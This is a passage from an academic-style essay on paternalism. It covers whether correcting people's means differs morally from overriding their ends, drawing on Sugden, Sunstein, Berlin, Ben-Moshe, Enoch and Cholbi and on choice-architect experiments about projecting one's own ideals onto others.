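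Purifying these preferences requires an answer, and Infante and colleagues argue that economists who expect to find one are picturing a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has stable and consistent preferences, but the shell interferes with its choices through inattention, muddled calculation and weak will. On this picture, removing the interference would reveal the agent's own preferences. Infante and colleagues object that nobody has given a psychological account of this agent. Economists explain the errors by known mental processes but assume the rationality underneath, although, as Kahneman had argued, rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

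One candidate for the inner agent is the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, in contrast to the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues doubt that System 2 can be that agent. System 1 evolved earlier, and System 2 seems to have developed as an addition that helps when System 1 runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason why such an addition should be able to run a life on its own, with a complete set of preferences.

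In their main thought experiment, Infante and colleagues accept the idea of an idealized self. Joe is an ordinary man who, in a cafeteria, takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with the same feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may have no rule for weighing one against the other, since information and computing power can't supply a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose, then, that he can't determine which is better for him overall. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to the one at the front, and they can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it.

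One could insist that a truly rational agent must have a settled preference. SuperReasoner would then have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily, and Joe would have had that preference beforehand only in a very thin sense. Joe's case differs from that of Scoccia's smokers because he has no ranking to override. But a helper who acts on the invented preference still isn't serving one of Joe's ends. The helper is filling a gap in them while claiming to have discovered what Joe already preferred.

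### A case with no false belief

The means view works best when a false belief explains the choice. Infante and colleagues discuss a famous case that involves no false belief. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people choose the certain $500,000 first and the 10% chance of $2.5 million second.

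No one who maximizes expected value, as Fred did with his boxes, can have both preferences. Let *a* be the value a person places on $500,000 and *b* the value of $2.5 million, and let getting nothing have a value of 0. Preferring the certain sum means *a* > 0.10*b* + 0.89*a*, which simplifies to 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*. Preferring the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the other pair means 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*, which contradicts the first inequality.

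An extrapolator can't fix this by replacing false probabilities with true ones, because the respondents already know all the probabilities. Something else has to change, and the theory of expected value doesn't determine what. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built his own theory on these principles, was at first drawn to the same inconsistent choices. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered lottery tickets and noticed that in both choices only tickets 1 to 11 made any difference. He found that he wouldn't swap a gift of $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues accept that Savage could make up his mind this way, but they deny that his route was the only right one, or that it reveals what another person who made the same choices really wanted.

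Infante and colleagues do allow some extrapolation. A doctor with an unconscious patient may have to decide using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can reasonably turn the answers into a consistent set and act on that. Infante and colleagues call this regularizing the data, and they accept it as long as nobody claims that the patient had the consistent preferences all along.

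### The exchange between Sugden and Sunstein

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) applied the argument to Thaler and Sunstein's promise to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". He thinks they switch between two meanings of the phrase. Sometimes the judge is a person who recognizes a lapse. Thaler once removed a bowl of cashew nuts before dinner because his guests were spoiling their appetites, and they immediately thanked him. At other times the judge is the error-free inner agent. In Sugden's example, Bill eats a high-fat diet for years, thinking it sensible, and has a heart attack. Bill never judged his diet to be bad for him, so "as judged by himself" can only mean as judged by a better-informed Bill.

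Sugden suspects that cases like the cashew nuts are much rarer than economists suppose. He imagines asking an overweight cafeteria customer why she chooses cake against expert advice. She might say that she always resolves not to and can't resist. But she might equally say that she loves sweet food and has no wish to live to a great age, that her thin grandparents died young anyway, or that the experts will change their minds in a few years. Even if she has broken a resolution, she might say that she doesn't believe in being obsessive. If she stands by that in a calm moment, Sugden says, nobody is entitled to claim that choosing the cake goes against her own judgment.

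Sunstein and Sugden partly agree in their 2018 comment and reply in the *International Review of Economics*. Both think text messages help the forgetful Luke, but Sugden would describe Luke's preference as independent of context rather than as existing before the nudge.

Sunstein and Sugden also agree that a nudge serves people who acknowledge a self-control problem and want help with it, but they disagree about how many such people there are. Sugden gives little weight to Sunstein's online survey because it asked about any self-control problem, large or small, in any part of life. He would look instead at how many people use devices to restrain themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, where a "panic button" led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. This test is stricter than the survey, but probably too strict, because people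 with weak self-control may well fail to press the button.

Sunstein also cites surveys in six countries, including the United States, Germany and Italy, in which large majorities approve of nudges toward healthy living. Sugden replies that people may approve because they think other people need nudging, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. One of the studies found that approval was the same whether the question described effects on "people" or on "you", but another found a difference.

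The central disagreement is about people whose judgment depends on how the options are presented. In Sunstein's example, Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, he agrees and is content. If the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it, he declines and is just as content. Sunstein admits that the test doesn't settle which option is better here, just as it didn't for Mary's insurance plans. But he thinks it still rules out some nudges, since one that left Thomas unhappy with the result would have failed.

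Sugden answers that even the contentment may not last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had chosen differently. His judgment of what makes him better off depends on the framing, so it can't be used to choose the framing. Sugden says that to decide which framing is better for Thomas, Thaler and Sunstein need a latent preference that stays the same however the doctor frames the choice, which again assumes the inner rational agent.

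Sunstein says he isn't quite sure what Sugden means by latent preferences, and his best reply is that he doesn't need the concept. He says that in many standard cases, a nudge changes the choices of people who are biased or lack information, but not those of better-informed people. Researchers can then use the informed choices as a guide, without a theory of an inner rational agent.

Where informed people choose consistently, this answers the charge that purification has no psychological basis. It helps less where they don't. Sunstein discusses Gretchen, who makes no errors, knows that her usual lunches are fattening and likes them, and starts eating salad when her cafeteria moves it to the front. He suggests that she is busy and takes what she sees because deciding isn't worth the effort. That is plausible for lunch but not for Thomas's operation. And even when informed people choose consistently,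 their choices still reflect the ends they themselves have. This matters more now that Sunstein uses such choices to evaluate regulation. Sugden (2023) reports in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?* that Sunstein argues cost–benefit analysis should rest on what consistent, informed and active choosers choose, and that this might favor fuel-economy standards over a carbon tax. Buyers who care less about fuel costs than the informed choosers do would have to live with those standards.

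### Berlin's warning

Much of this dispute repeats, in technical terms, an argument that the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin made in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin distinguishes freedom from interference by others from the freedom of being one's own master. He thinks the idea of self-mastery is innocent at first but easily leads people to divide the self into a "real" self, which is rational and knows what will satisfy it in the long run, and an impulsive everyday self that the real self must discipline. Rulers who accept this division can ignore what people say they want and bully them in the name of their "real" selves.

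Berlin grants that it is possible, and sometimes justifiable, to coerce people for the sake of a goal they would pursue if they were more enlightened, and that this may sometimes benefit them. But he rejects the further claim that because people would choose the goal if they were wiser, they have already chosen it. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it equates what a person would choose "if he were something he is not" with what the person actually seeks. The practical danger is that a state can then deny that it is coercing people, even as they resist, on the grounds that they have secretly willed what it does to them.

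Berlin's complaint is thus about misdescription, and it supports Scoccia's definition more than it supports a ban on extrapolating. A helper who says, "You would want this if you knew more, and I am going to act on that although you don't want it now," is being honest, though one can argue about whether the helper is right. The impersonation begins when the helper leaves out the admission that they are acting against what the person now wants. The temptation to leave this out is strong because, as Berlin remarks at the start of the lecture, people who agree on ends have only technical questions left to settle, and these don't require a vote.

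Nudges are very different from the tyrannies Berlin had in mind, because people can usually ignore them. But Sunstein shares some of Berlin's unease. He concedes that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge passes the test by changing people's preferences, and he quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

### What survives

None of these objections defeats the diamond case. Fred wants the diamond now, so giving him box B serves an end he actually has. The helper also doesn't need to find a rational agent inside Fred. Infante and colleagues allow that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as a household buying its energy on one tariff when another supplier sells exactly the same product for less. Prices rank the tariffs objectively, and the location of the diamond does the same for the boxes. Berlin's charge fails too, because Fred actually seeks a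 diamond. The case for giving him box B could still fail only if he wanted to do his own guessing.

Bill, with his high-fat diet, is closer to Fred than Sugden's discussion may suggest. Sugden shows that Bill never judged his diet to be a mistake, and so never wanted anyone to nudge him out of it. But means paternalism requires that the end be the person's own, whether or not they have noticed their mistake. If Bill has always wanted to stay alive, telling him about his arteries serves that end. It is uncertain how much good food he would give up for how many extra years. A helper can try to learn his view on this, but if he has none, a helper who moves him to a leaner diet is making that trade-off for him.

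The objections therefore apply more readily to the weights given to a person's ends than to the ends themselves. The two objections can't both apply to the same choice. Scoccia's applies when the idealized self has a definite ranking that differs from the person's own, and the one from Infante and colleagues applies when improving the person's knowledge and reasoning yields no definite ranking. Ted, who smokes and wishes he didn't, fits neither description well. He already has a view about which of his wants he should act on, so a helper who sides with that view is not bringing in a value from outside.

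## The view that it is a third kind: correcting ends by the person's own standard

A helper who backs Ted's wish to quit against his craving corrects one of Ted's ends by Ted's own standard. Ben-Moshe treats this kind of help as a separate category, internal paternalism, distinct from external paternalism, which corrects people's values by a standard that isn't theirs.

### Mr. R. and the Jehovah's Witness

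His main example is Mr. R., a 42-year-old married father of three whose horse threw him during a competition, shattering two vertebrae in his neck. He can't move anything below the neck, and he will need a wheelchair and a portable ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, after his doctors have explained this, he tells his wife "we should let me go" and asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. He is fully competent to decide. But two years earlier he had thought about just such an accident and told his wife that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition.

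An intern thinks the hospital should refuse his request. She argues that the trauma has distorted his identity and that he isn't thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by.

Ben-Moshe compares the intern with a physician who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness during an operation, although the patient refused it on religious grounds. Both would override what the patient now values for the patient's own good. But the physician considers the refusal mistaken because society considers such beliefs mistaken, whereas the intern relies on the judgment she thinks Mr. R. himself would make under better conditions.

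Those conditions can describe either of two selves. The true self consists of the person's fairly stable core values, which they hold most strongly and which are most central to their other values. The ideal self is the present person with more imagination or more coherent values. Evidence about the true self usually comes from the past, like Mr. R.'s remark to his wife, while claims about the ideal self are predictions. For example, if Mr. R. asked to die immediately but also said that he most wanted to see his daughter give birth next month, the inconsistency would be reason to expect him to revise one of these wishes.

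Extrapolated preferences are the preferences of the ideal self. They can differ from those of the true self, and may do so here. When Mr. R. was healthy, he could only imagine paralysis. Now he has experienced it, but only for a few days. If he knew that life better, he might agree with what he said two years ago or with what he says now.

### The two tests

Ben-Moshe asks two questions about any standard that a helper uses to call someone's values mistaken:

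- **Origin:** Does the standard consist of the person's own value judgments under suitable conditions?
- **Recognition:** Could the person come to recognize the standard's authority by deliberating?

A person passes the recognition test only if they could come to accept the new values by reasoning from their present ones. Accepting them because of a blow to the head or a nonrational conversion doesn't count. The idea comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. The person needn't be able to deliberate well now. If Mr. R. could immediately reason his way to accepting treatment, paternalism would be unnecessary.

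The recognition test also limits what the helper may do. Someone who sincerely believes that Mr. R. could come to agree should leave his ability to deliberate intact, so the doctors may decline to switch off the ventilator but shouldn't cloud his thinking. They must also be ready to give up if he talks the matter through for a long time and still prefers to die. Ben-Moshe says they should then concede that this may be what he really values. In the meantime, they should keep explaining why they think he could change his mind to others who can hold them to account. These limits make the intern's proposal more like a delay, which is easier to defend because the doctors can still disconnect the ventilator in three months but can't undo disconnecting it today.

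Paternalism can pass one test and fail the other. In principle, someone might argue a Jehovah's Witness into accepting society's view, which would pass the recognition test but not the origin test. Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism that passes both is the easiest to justify.

### How close it comes to means paternalism

Strictly speaking, internal paternalism is about ends. The intern thinks Mr. R. is wrong to prefer death, not that he has chosen a poor way of getting what he wants. In Dworkin's terms, this makes her a strong paternalist, and Scoccia's definition would make her an ends paternalist.

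Yet Ben-Moshe finds that most arguments for means paternalism also apply to the intern. Conly defends interference that reflects people's actual values, "not the values we might like them to have", and the intern could defend keeping Mr. R. alive in the same way.

Ben-Moshe therefore suggests that the distinction between means and ends may not be very useful. Paternalists could drop it and ask only whether their standard is internal or external. Means paternalism would then be the limiting case of internal paternalism, in which the current self already is the true or ideal self, as with Fred and his boxes.

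This joins the two elegantly, but it stretches Conly's words. To apply her phrase to the intern, Ben-Moshe has to write "actual (true or idealized) values", but Scoccia and Berlin insist on the difference between actual and idealized values. Ben-Moshe himself allows that the older distinction is worth keeping if it matters morally whether the helper thinks the person's values are mistaken.

He also thinks internal paternalism can make people more autonomous by protecting them from choices that aren't fully their own. Such protection doesn't always favor medical treatment. If a lifelong Jehovah's Witness suddenly agreed to accept a blood transfusion, the choice would be out of character, which would be a reason to doubt that it was fully autonomous.

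### Testing extrapolated preferences

Some extrapolations pass both tests. Suppose Le Grand's Jane would care more about her later years if she could fully imagine being ill in them. That standard would be her own, and she could plausibly come to accept it by talking to ill people and thinking about what they say.

The Fred who comes to love music and find diamonds dull passes only the origin test. The new values would be his, but he would acquire them through years of listening, and no argument could bring today's Fred to share them. Even if those years count as a long deliberation, Ben-Moshe keeps the idealization modest and its conditions easy for the actual person to reach, to reassure readers that the ideal self is still the same person. A self with years of education that the person never had is at a much greater distance, in Yudkowsky's sense. Ben-Moshe urges caution where the person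 couldn't recognize the values even after deliberating, because they would be as foreign to that person as society's. He adds that one could still regard imposing them as weaker than imposing society's values, since they originate with the person.

The philosopher Kalle Grill, in *Respect for what?*, also worries about idealizing too far. A person could always learn more facts, and any of them might change what the person wants, so the preferences of a fully informed self may have little to do with the actual person. Grill instead proposes that helpers respect people's choices and all their actual preferences, but give extra weight to what he calls true preferences. These are a subset of the preferences a person already has, chosen so that the world could satisfy all of them together. When two conflict, the less intense one is dropped. This filter never adds a preference, so it seems certain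 to pass the origin test.

Grill applies the filter to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs blood. Many Witnesses expect to live forever in a paradise on earth. He thinks this can't happen, so the filter removes the preference for it. Without that preference, the wish to recover may well outweigh the wish to avoid a transfusion. He concludes that doctors have some reason to give the blood even against the patient's choice, though that choice and the unfiltered preferences still count against doing so.

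Ben-Moshe used a transfusion like this one to illustrate external paternalism, but here it follows from a procedure that uses only the patient's own preferences. The procedure also relies on the helper's belief that there will be no paradise. If that belief is true, the transfusion corrects a factual error, as telling Fred about the boxes does. But to the patient, the transfusion would look like an outsider rejecting her religion. The recognition test protects her more than the origin test alone, which gives her little protection, because a devout believer is unlikely to reason her way to the filtered list.

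### Why mind an idealized self less than a stranger?

Ben-Moshe raises an objection to his own view. A patient who is given treatment she refused may resent it as an assault, and she may not be consoled to hear that a better version of herself would have wanted it. It is unclear why she should mind this less than living by a stranger's values.

He answers that it depends on whether she could come to recognize the idealized self's authority. If she could, the helper is respecting her own authority over what she values. He adds that the idealized self would endorse deferring to its judgment.

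The last point adds little, because a stranger might also endorse deferring to their own judgment. Ben-Moshe compares it to the philosopher John Davis's proposal that, when a person's preferences conflict, others should follow any third preference the person has about how to resolve the conflict. This rule is good when the person actually has such a preference. If Mr. R. had told his wife to ignore any request to die that he made in the first months after an accident, the intern would have a much stronger case. But he told her only that he would never prefer death.

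The main answer is better but incomplete. People can sometimes come to recognize external standards, so a stranger's standard, if well argued, might pass the recognition test too. The test explains why it is better to impose values that a person could accept, but not why it matters that they are hers. The answer also uses a second hypothetical to defend the first. On this answer, the patient should accept what she would want under better conditions because she would accept the authority of those conditions if she thought about it. But she does not yet want those things or accept that authority.

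### When consent never given counts

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch asks when it matters that someone would have consented. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake. It seems that the doctor may go ahead, but Enoch discusses two objections to using her hypothetical consent to explain why. The first is that consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it, so consent she would have given is no substitute for actual consent. The second is that she would have consented for reasons, such as wanting to live, and these reasons seem to justify the transfusion by themselves.

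He answers the second objection with an analogy from science. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological effect occurs regardless of which structure is responsible, solubility explains the effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she fears death, obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her regardless of which reason she would have had, her hypothetical consent explains the permission better than any one of these reasons does.

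The reply works for conditions such as "if she were awake" or "if she knew the facts". Enoch doubts that it works for "if she were rational", at least when being rational means responding to good reasons and not just choosing effective means. We must decide which reasons are good before we can say what she would agree to, and the justification then comes from those reasons rather than from her hypothetical agreement. The same problem arises with "if she were wiser", as it did for the official who was sure that wise people would be devout.

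Enoch answers the objection that hypothetical consent is no substitute for actual consent by asking why actual consent matters in a given case, and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids it, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the believer is at least more troubling. His reason is that the believer identifies with her faith and wants to act on it, whereas the frightened patient may regard his fear as something foreign that he would like to be rid of. Rationality doesn't explain the difference, because Enoch stipulates that both patients would drop their objections if they were rational.

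Enoch calls the relevant value non-alienation, meaning that a person's life fits their deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value when the imagined conditions bring out commitments the person already has. This supports the helper who sides with Ted against his craving, if Ted is as committed to quitting as he seems. It doesn't support giving Fred a piano now, because he has no commitment to music yet. A helper may still be unsure what to do when the person does have a commitment. Enoch imagines an unconscious believer whose faith forbids blood transfusions but who, if awake, would weaken at the prospect of death and ask for one. He admits that he doesn't know whether to follow the man's faith or the choice he would have made.

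Actual consent also protects what Enoch calls sovereignty, or having the final say. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt even when he insists. Her refusal doesn't threaten any deep commitment of his, but how much salt to put on his dinner is his decision. Since he has made it, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. He thinks sovereignty matters enormously in sex and in politics, where a government could match its policies to everyone's deep commitments and still be a dictatorship.

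In one of his examples, correcting an apparent slip in a composer's score may respect her sovereignty, but not if she is present and insists that it isn't a mistake. Likewise, handing Fred box B doesn't respect his sovereignty if he knows the argument and still insists on box A.

This distinction gives a better answer to the patient who asks why she should mind being overruled by an idealized self less than by a stranger. In both cases she loses the final say, but a stranger's values may also conflict with her deepest commitments. If the idealized self shares those commitments, she has less reason to mind, though she still has some. Mr. R. is awake and has asked his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. If the intern refuses, she can't claim to be respecting his sovereignty, even if she is right about his deepest values.

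A gentler method can leave a person the final say but still reduce their autonomy. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) imagines that he keeps kosher but is sometimes weak in the presence of bacon, so the owner of his cafeteria places it away from eye level. He can still take the bacon, and leaving it fits his deep commitments, but he leaves it largely because of where the owner put it, not through his own control. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck. He thinks full autonomy requires people to live by their commitments through their own control, and that a nudge undermines this even when it steers them toward what they already value. He doesn't conclude that such nudges are always wrong, and someone in Ted's position might gladly accept the loss of autonomy if it got him to stop smoking.

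## Whether the line between means and ends carries moral weight

If a nudge toward a person's own commitments can still take away some of their autonomy, correcting means may not be so much easier to justify than overriding ends. Whether acting on extrapolated preferences counts as means paternalism or ends paternalism would then matter less.

### Three arguments for a moral difference

One argument for giving the line moral weight is that means paternalism doesn't impose anyone else's values on the person being helped. If a helper hands Fred box B, Fred can complain that someone else made his decision. If the helper gives him a piano instead, Fred can also complain that he must live by someone else's idea of what is worth having. This shows that ends paternalism faces an extra objection, but not that the objection to both kinds is minor.

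Another argument for giving the line moral weight is that an outsider can check whether the diamond is in box A by opening it, but has no comparable way to check whether Fred is wrong to care about diamonds. Bernheim's greater trust in people's direct judgments reflects a similar asymmetry. However, checking the facts is not enough to show that someone has made a mistake. We can calculate the fuel costs of a car that uses a lot of fuel without knowing whether its buyer would rather have the money or the acceleration. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, the economist Max Grossmann (2024) adds that deciding which information a person needs is itself a subjective judgment.

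People are also more likely to approve of means paternalism afterwards. Edna wanted a pension all along, so she has a reason to welcome automatic enrollment as soon as she notices it. If a helper overrides someone's ends, that person has no such reason unless their ends change. But ends may sometimes change, as with Jonathan and his phone, so people can come to approve of either kind of paternalism.

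An extrapolator that is always right about what a person would want under improved conditions needs no outside check. The person's idealized self would approve of what it does, but the actual person may never become that self and so may never approve. The remaining argument, about foreign values, favors the extrapolator only if the idealized self has kept the person's ends.

The argument about evidence matters most for an extrapolator that makes mistakes, because mistakes about means tend to come to light, while mistakes about an idealized self's ends can go unnoticed indefinitely. If the helper is wrong about the diamond, Fred opens the box, finds it empty and complains. If the helper wrongly predicts that an educated Fred would love music, today's Fred will dislike the piano, but he would have disliked it even if the prediction had been right. His dislike therefore doesn't reveal the mistake,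 and the helper can always reply that Fred isn't educated yet.

### Wronging people while serving their ends

Some philosophers think that replacing a person's judgment with one's own wrongs them even if it gets them exactly what they wanted. Scoccia reconstructs this as a Kantian objection. Kant held that we owe respect to people as rational agents, who set ends for themselves and work out how to pursue them. Someone who decides for them how to pursue their ends fails to show that respect.

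The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks the wrong in paternalism is taking over matters that are legitimately within another person's control because one believes one's own judgment is better. In a passage quoted in Michael Cholbi's *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), she calls this an "intrusion into and insult to" the person's range of agency. By this standard, even an extrapolator that is always right wrongs the person if it takes over, because Shiffrin thinks superior judgment doesn't entitle anyone to do so. An extrapolator that errs may also do harm, but it would have wronged the person even if it had been right. Permission makes more difference than accuracy, since a driver who switches on a GPS has decided to rely on it, and the device therefore isn't displacing the driver's judgment.

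Cholbi agrees that correcting means can wrong people, but he thinks some intrusions are worse than others. He distinguishes three powers that a person uses in choosing and acting:

- **Recognition** is seeing an option as having something to be said for it.
- **Discrimination** is choosing which of those options to pursue.
- **Satisfaction** is carrying out the choice effectively.

Cholbi's example is a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. She could try to keep him from ever noticing the appeal of alcohol by choosing restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel during advertisements and interfering in his friendships. This would bypass his power of recognition. She could instead exaggerate the dangers of drinking, which would distort his power of discrimination. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide from him that a hard-drinking friend has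 called to invite him out. This would interfere only with his power of satisfaction. All three plans involve deception, so Cholbi's comparison doesn't depend on one being dishonest and another honest.

He thinks hiding the phone call is the least serious wrong and suppressing all awareness of alcohol the most serious. One reason is that choosing what to pursue makes people the particular agents they are, whereas anyone with the same aim and resources would face much the same problem of how to achieve it. The other is that the mother shows less mistrust when she hides the call, since she accepts her son's decision and doubts only that he will stick to it.

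So for Cholbi, the moral difference between correcting means and overriding ends is one of degree. He thinks a large enough benefit can justify paternalism, but that interfering with a more fundamental power requires a larger benefit. The method also matters. Tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert interferes only with her power of satisfaction, yet it may be worse overall than misleading her about how good the dessert is.

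Cholbi says that paternalists see people as choosing badly either by defeating ends they already have or by failing to pursue ends they would have if they were more reflective or knowledgeable. An extrapolator that gives Fred the diamond addresses the first kind of failure, and one that gives him a piano addresses the second. Cholbi's view fairly clearly implies that the piano needs a stronger justification, even if both extrapolators are always right. An extrapolator that errs still displaces Fred's judgment but may bring him no compensating benefit. Cholbi advises conscientious paternalists to interfere with the least fundamental power that will achieve their aim.

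One objection is that people's judgment is often unreliable, so mistrusting it can be accurate. Cholbi answers that anyone who can reason can also reason badly, and that we don't respect people as agents if we respect them only when they reason well. He draws on the philosopher Ian Carter, who thinks that once people meet a minimum standard of ability, we should refuse to let differences in their abilities affect how we treat them. Cholbi compares this to a judge who sets aside hearsay even though it may be true.

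This is hard to reconcile with extrapolation. To work out how a wiser Fred would decide, a helper has to study where the actual Fred reasons poorly, and then act on the findings. Carter asks us not to do that to competent adults. His view still allows someone to say a few words to Lonnie about dehydration, which would do a lot of good, so it is less strict in such cases than it seems. Cholbi thinks that offering someone reasons usually avoids paternalism, provided they have time to consider the reasons for themselves.

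There is also a practical reason not to treat "only correcting means" as a general permission. Jessica Begon's survey *Recent Work on: Paternalism* discusses the view that others may protect people from choices that are not fully voluntary. She points out that everyone makes such choices some of the time, and that the same reasoning can support banning an activity outright because people often do it without thinking. She also quotes Richard Arneson, who observes that someone's settled values may include a liking for impetuous decisions. A helper who treats every hasty choice as a faulty means would override that person's ends.

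### Putting welfare first

Other philosophers doubt that the line is important because they think it protects people too little. Begon notes that a rule against interfering with voluntary choices sets no limit on how badly people may harm themselves. A rule against overriding people's ends likewise sets no limit when the harm follows from what they really value.

The philosopher Jason Hanna defends paternalism in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), arguing that we may intervene in people's affairs whenever this serves their best interests and doesn't wrong anyone else. On this view, a measure isn't ruled out because it overrides someone's ends. If Scoccia's miser would be much better off spending his savings on his own comfort, we have a reason to get him to do so, even though he disagrees.

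A welfare-based account can still treat the line between means and ends as a useful rule of thumb. People usually know a lot about what is good for them, and their lives tend to go better when they get what they care about. Overriding their ends will therefore often do them less good than helping them achieve those ends. But this generalization about results has exceptions.

On Hanna's view, an extrapolator may replace a person's ends whenever doing so is good for them overall and wrongs nobody else. Whether an extrapolator that perfectly predicts a person's idealized wants is also right about what is good for them depends on what welfare is. If a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want for them, as Railton thinks, then the extrapolator is always right about their good. But if a person's good is happiness, the extrapolator can be right about their idealized wants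 and still make them worse off. Sunstein's tennis player, for example, chooses excellence over enjoyment, and her informed self might do the same.

Suppose an extrapolator is right with probability *q*, and that acting on its conclusion brings a gain *G* if it is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong. Acting does more good than harm on average if *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*. The extrapolator therefore needs to be right more than half the time if the loss equals the gain, and more than 80% of the time if the loss is four times the gain. Fred loses a diamond if a helper is wrong about which box holds the diamond, but he may lose much of what he cares about if the helper is wrong about his ends, and the helper may never find out.

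Sunstein thinks the strongest objections to paternalism concern welfare more than autonomy. Officials may ignore differences between people, prevent them from learning for themselves, give in to pressure from interest groups, or make the same errors as everyone else. These are objections to fallible helpers, so they should weaken as the helpers improve.

Someone who cares only about welfare may agree with Cholbi that today's helpers should mostly keep to correcting means. They would disagree about a helper that was much better at extrapolating preferences. The welfare theorist would let it override more ends as its record improved. Cholbi would count the greater benefit in its favor but would still consider overriding someone's ends a wrong that the benefit had to outweigh. For Shiffrin, a good record would not be any reason for the helper to take over a person's decisions.

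### Do people who correct means project their own ends?

Since so much depends on how helpers err, it is useful to know what people actually do when they can restrict someone else's choices. Bernheim and two other economists tested this in an experiment that the *American Economic Review* published in 2021. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, recruited 303 people in Cologne as "choice architects", who decided which options later participants, the "choosers", could have. Each option combined a payment that day with a payment six months later, and taking more money early meant getting less in total. One menu offered:

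| Option | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €12 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 |

The architects could withhold any options as long as they left at least one. They could also write the chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so those who only wanted to give advice didn't need to withhold anything. Their own pay didn't depend on what they decided for the chooser.

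Across four such menus, the architects withheld the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 38% of the architects never withheld anything. One who did explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." When architects restricted a menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser in 65% of cases and worse in 26%.

That sounds like means paternalism. People often give extra weight to what happens now and regret it later, which economists call present bias, and the architect may have wanted to protect the chooser from it. Ambuehl and colleagues tested this by delaying all the payments in some rounds by a week. With no money available immediately, there is less temptation to protect anyone from. The architects seemed to understand this, since they chose €0.31 less of the early payment for themselves when there was a delay and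 expected choosers to take €0.23 less. But they didn't relax their restrictions, which if anything became slightly tighter. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the architects disapproved of impatience itself.

This disapproval might have come from architects projecting their own mistakes, keeping others from options they wished they could resist themselves. The less patient architects should then have been stricter, whereas the opposite should hold if architects were projecting their own ideals. Ambuehl and colleagues had measured the architects' patience online three to six days earlier, using differently structured choices so that the architects could not easily copy their own answers. The results fit the projection of ideals. Among architects who ever restricted a menu, the most patient allowed choosers about €1.04 less of the early payment than the least patient did, out of a maximum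 possible difference of €5.

The same pattern appeared when architects had to pick a single option for the chooser, even among architects who had never withheld an option. It also held for real policies. The German participants were asked about taxes in Switzerland, which they would not have to pay. Smokers were less likely to support higher tobacco taxes, and frequent binge drinkers were less likely to support higher alcohol taxes.

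The architects did care what choosers thought, and were stricter with impatient people who said they often regretted their decisions than with impatient people who were happy as they were. But they overestimated how similar others were to themselves. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more early than the most patient architects expected. As a result, patient architects were more likely to underestimate how often their restrictions would change a choice. Among architects who imposed restrictions, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated this, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter.

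Projecting one's ideals onto others weakens the argument that outsiders can check mistakes about means. Ambuehl and colleagues use the term for both people who think others share their ideals and people who think others ought to. Those who think others share their ideals will sincerely believe that they are correcting means. A patient choice architect may see someone take €4 now instead of €15 in six months and conclude that the chooser has made a mistake. If the chooser simply gives less weight to later money, the architect is supplying an end.

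Some architects may only have been guarding against careless answers, because giving up €9 in total to get €4 today is an odd choice. Ambuehl and colleagues checked this with rounds in which both payments came on the same day, one of them in tokens whose value only the chooser knew. Here the architects had no reason to disapprove of anyone's preferences, but a chooser could still make a mistake. The architects withheld options and called this helpful in 11.7% of these rounds, compared with 26.0% of the ordinary ones. Guarding against mistakes may therefore explain some of the restrictions, but probably less than half. The participants were also mostly deciding about small sums of money. Doctors or officials might project less, and Ambuehl and colleagues hope to test such professionals.

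A follow-up by Grossmann comes closer to extrapolation. Choosers decided between €15 for certain and a lottery worth €16 on average, and some of them didn't know the odds. In his two experiments, choice architects intervened over 60% less often when choosers were fully informed. So people treat ignorance as a reason to interfere, much as Mill did in his bridge example.

Grossmann then told some architects which option an uninformed chooser would have picked with full information. This gave them the chooser's extrapolated preference with no risk of getting it wrong. They made use of it, but their own preference influenced what they imposed to a similar extent. He describes their aim with a simple formula, in which the value of imposing option *z* is

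*W*(*z*) = *φU*(*z*) + (1 − *φ*)*V*(*z*).

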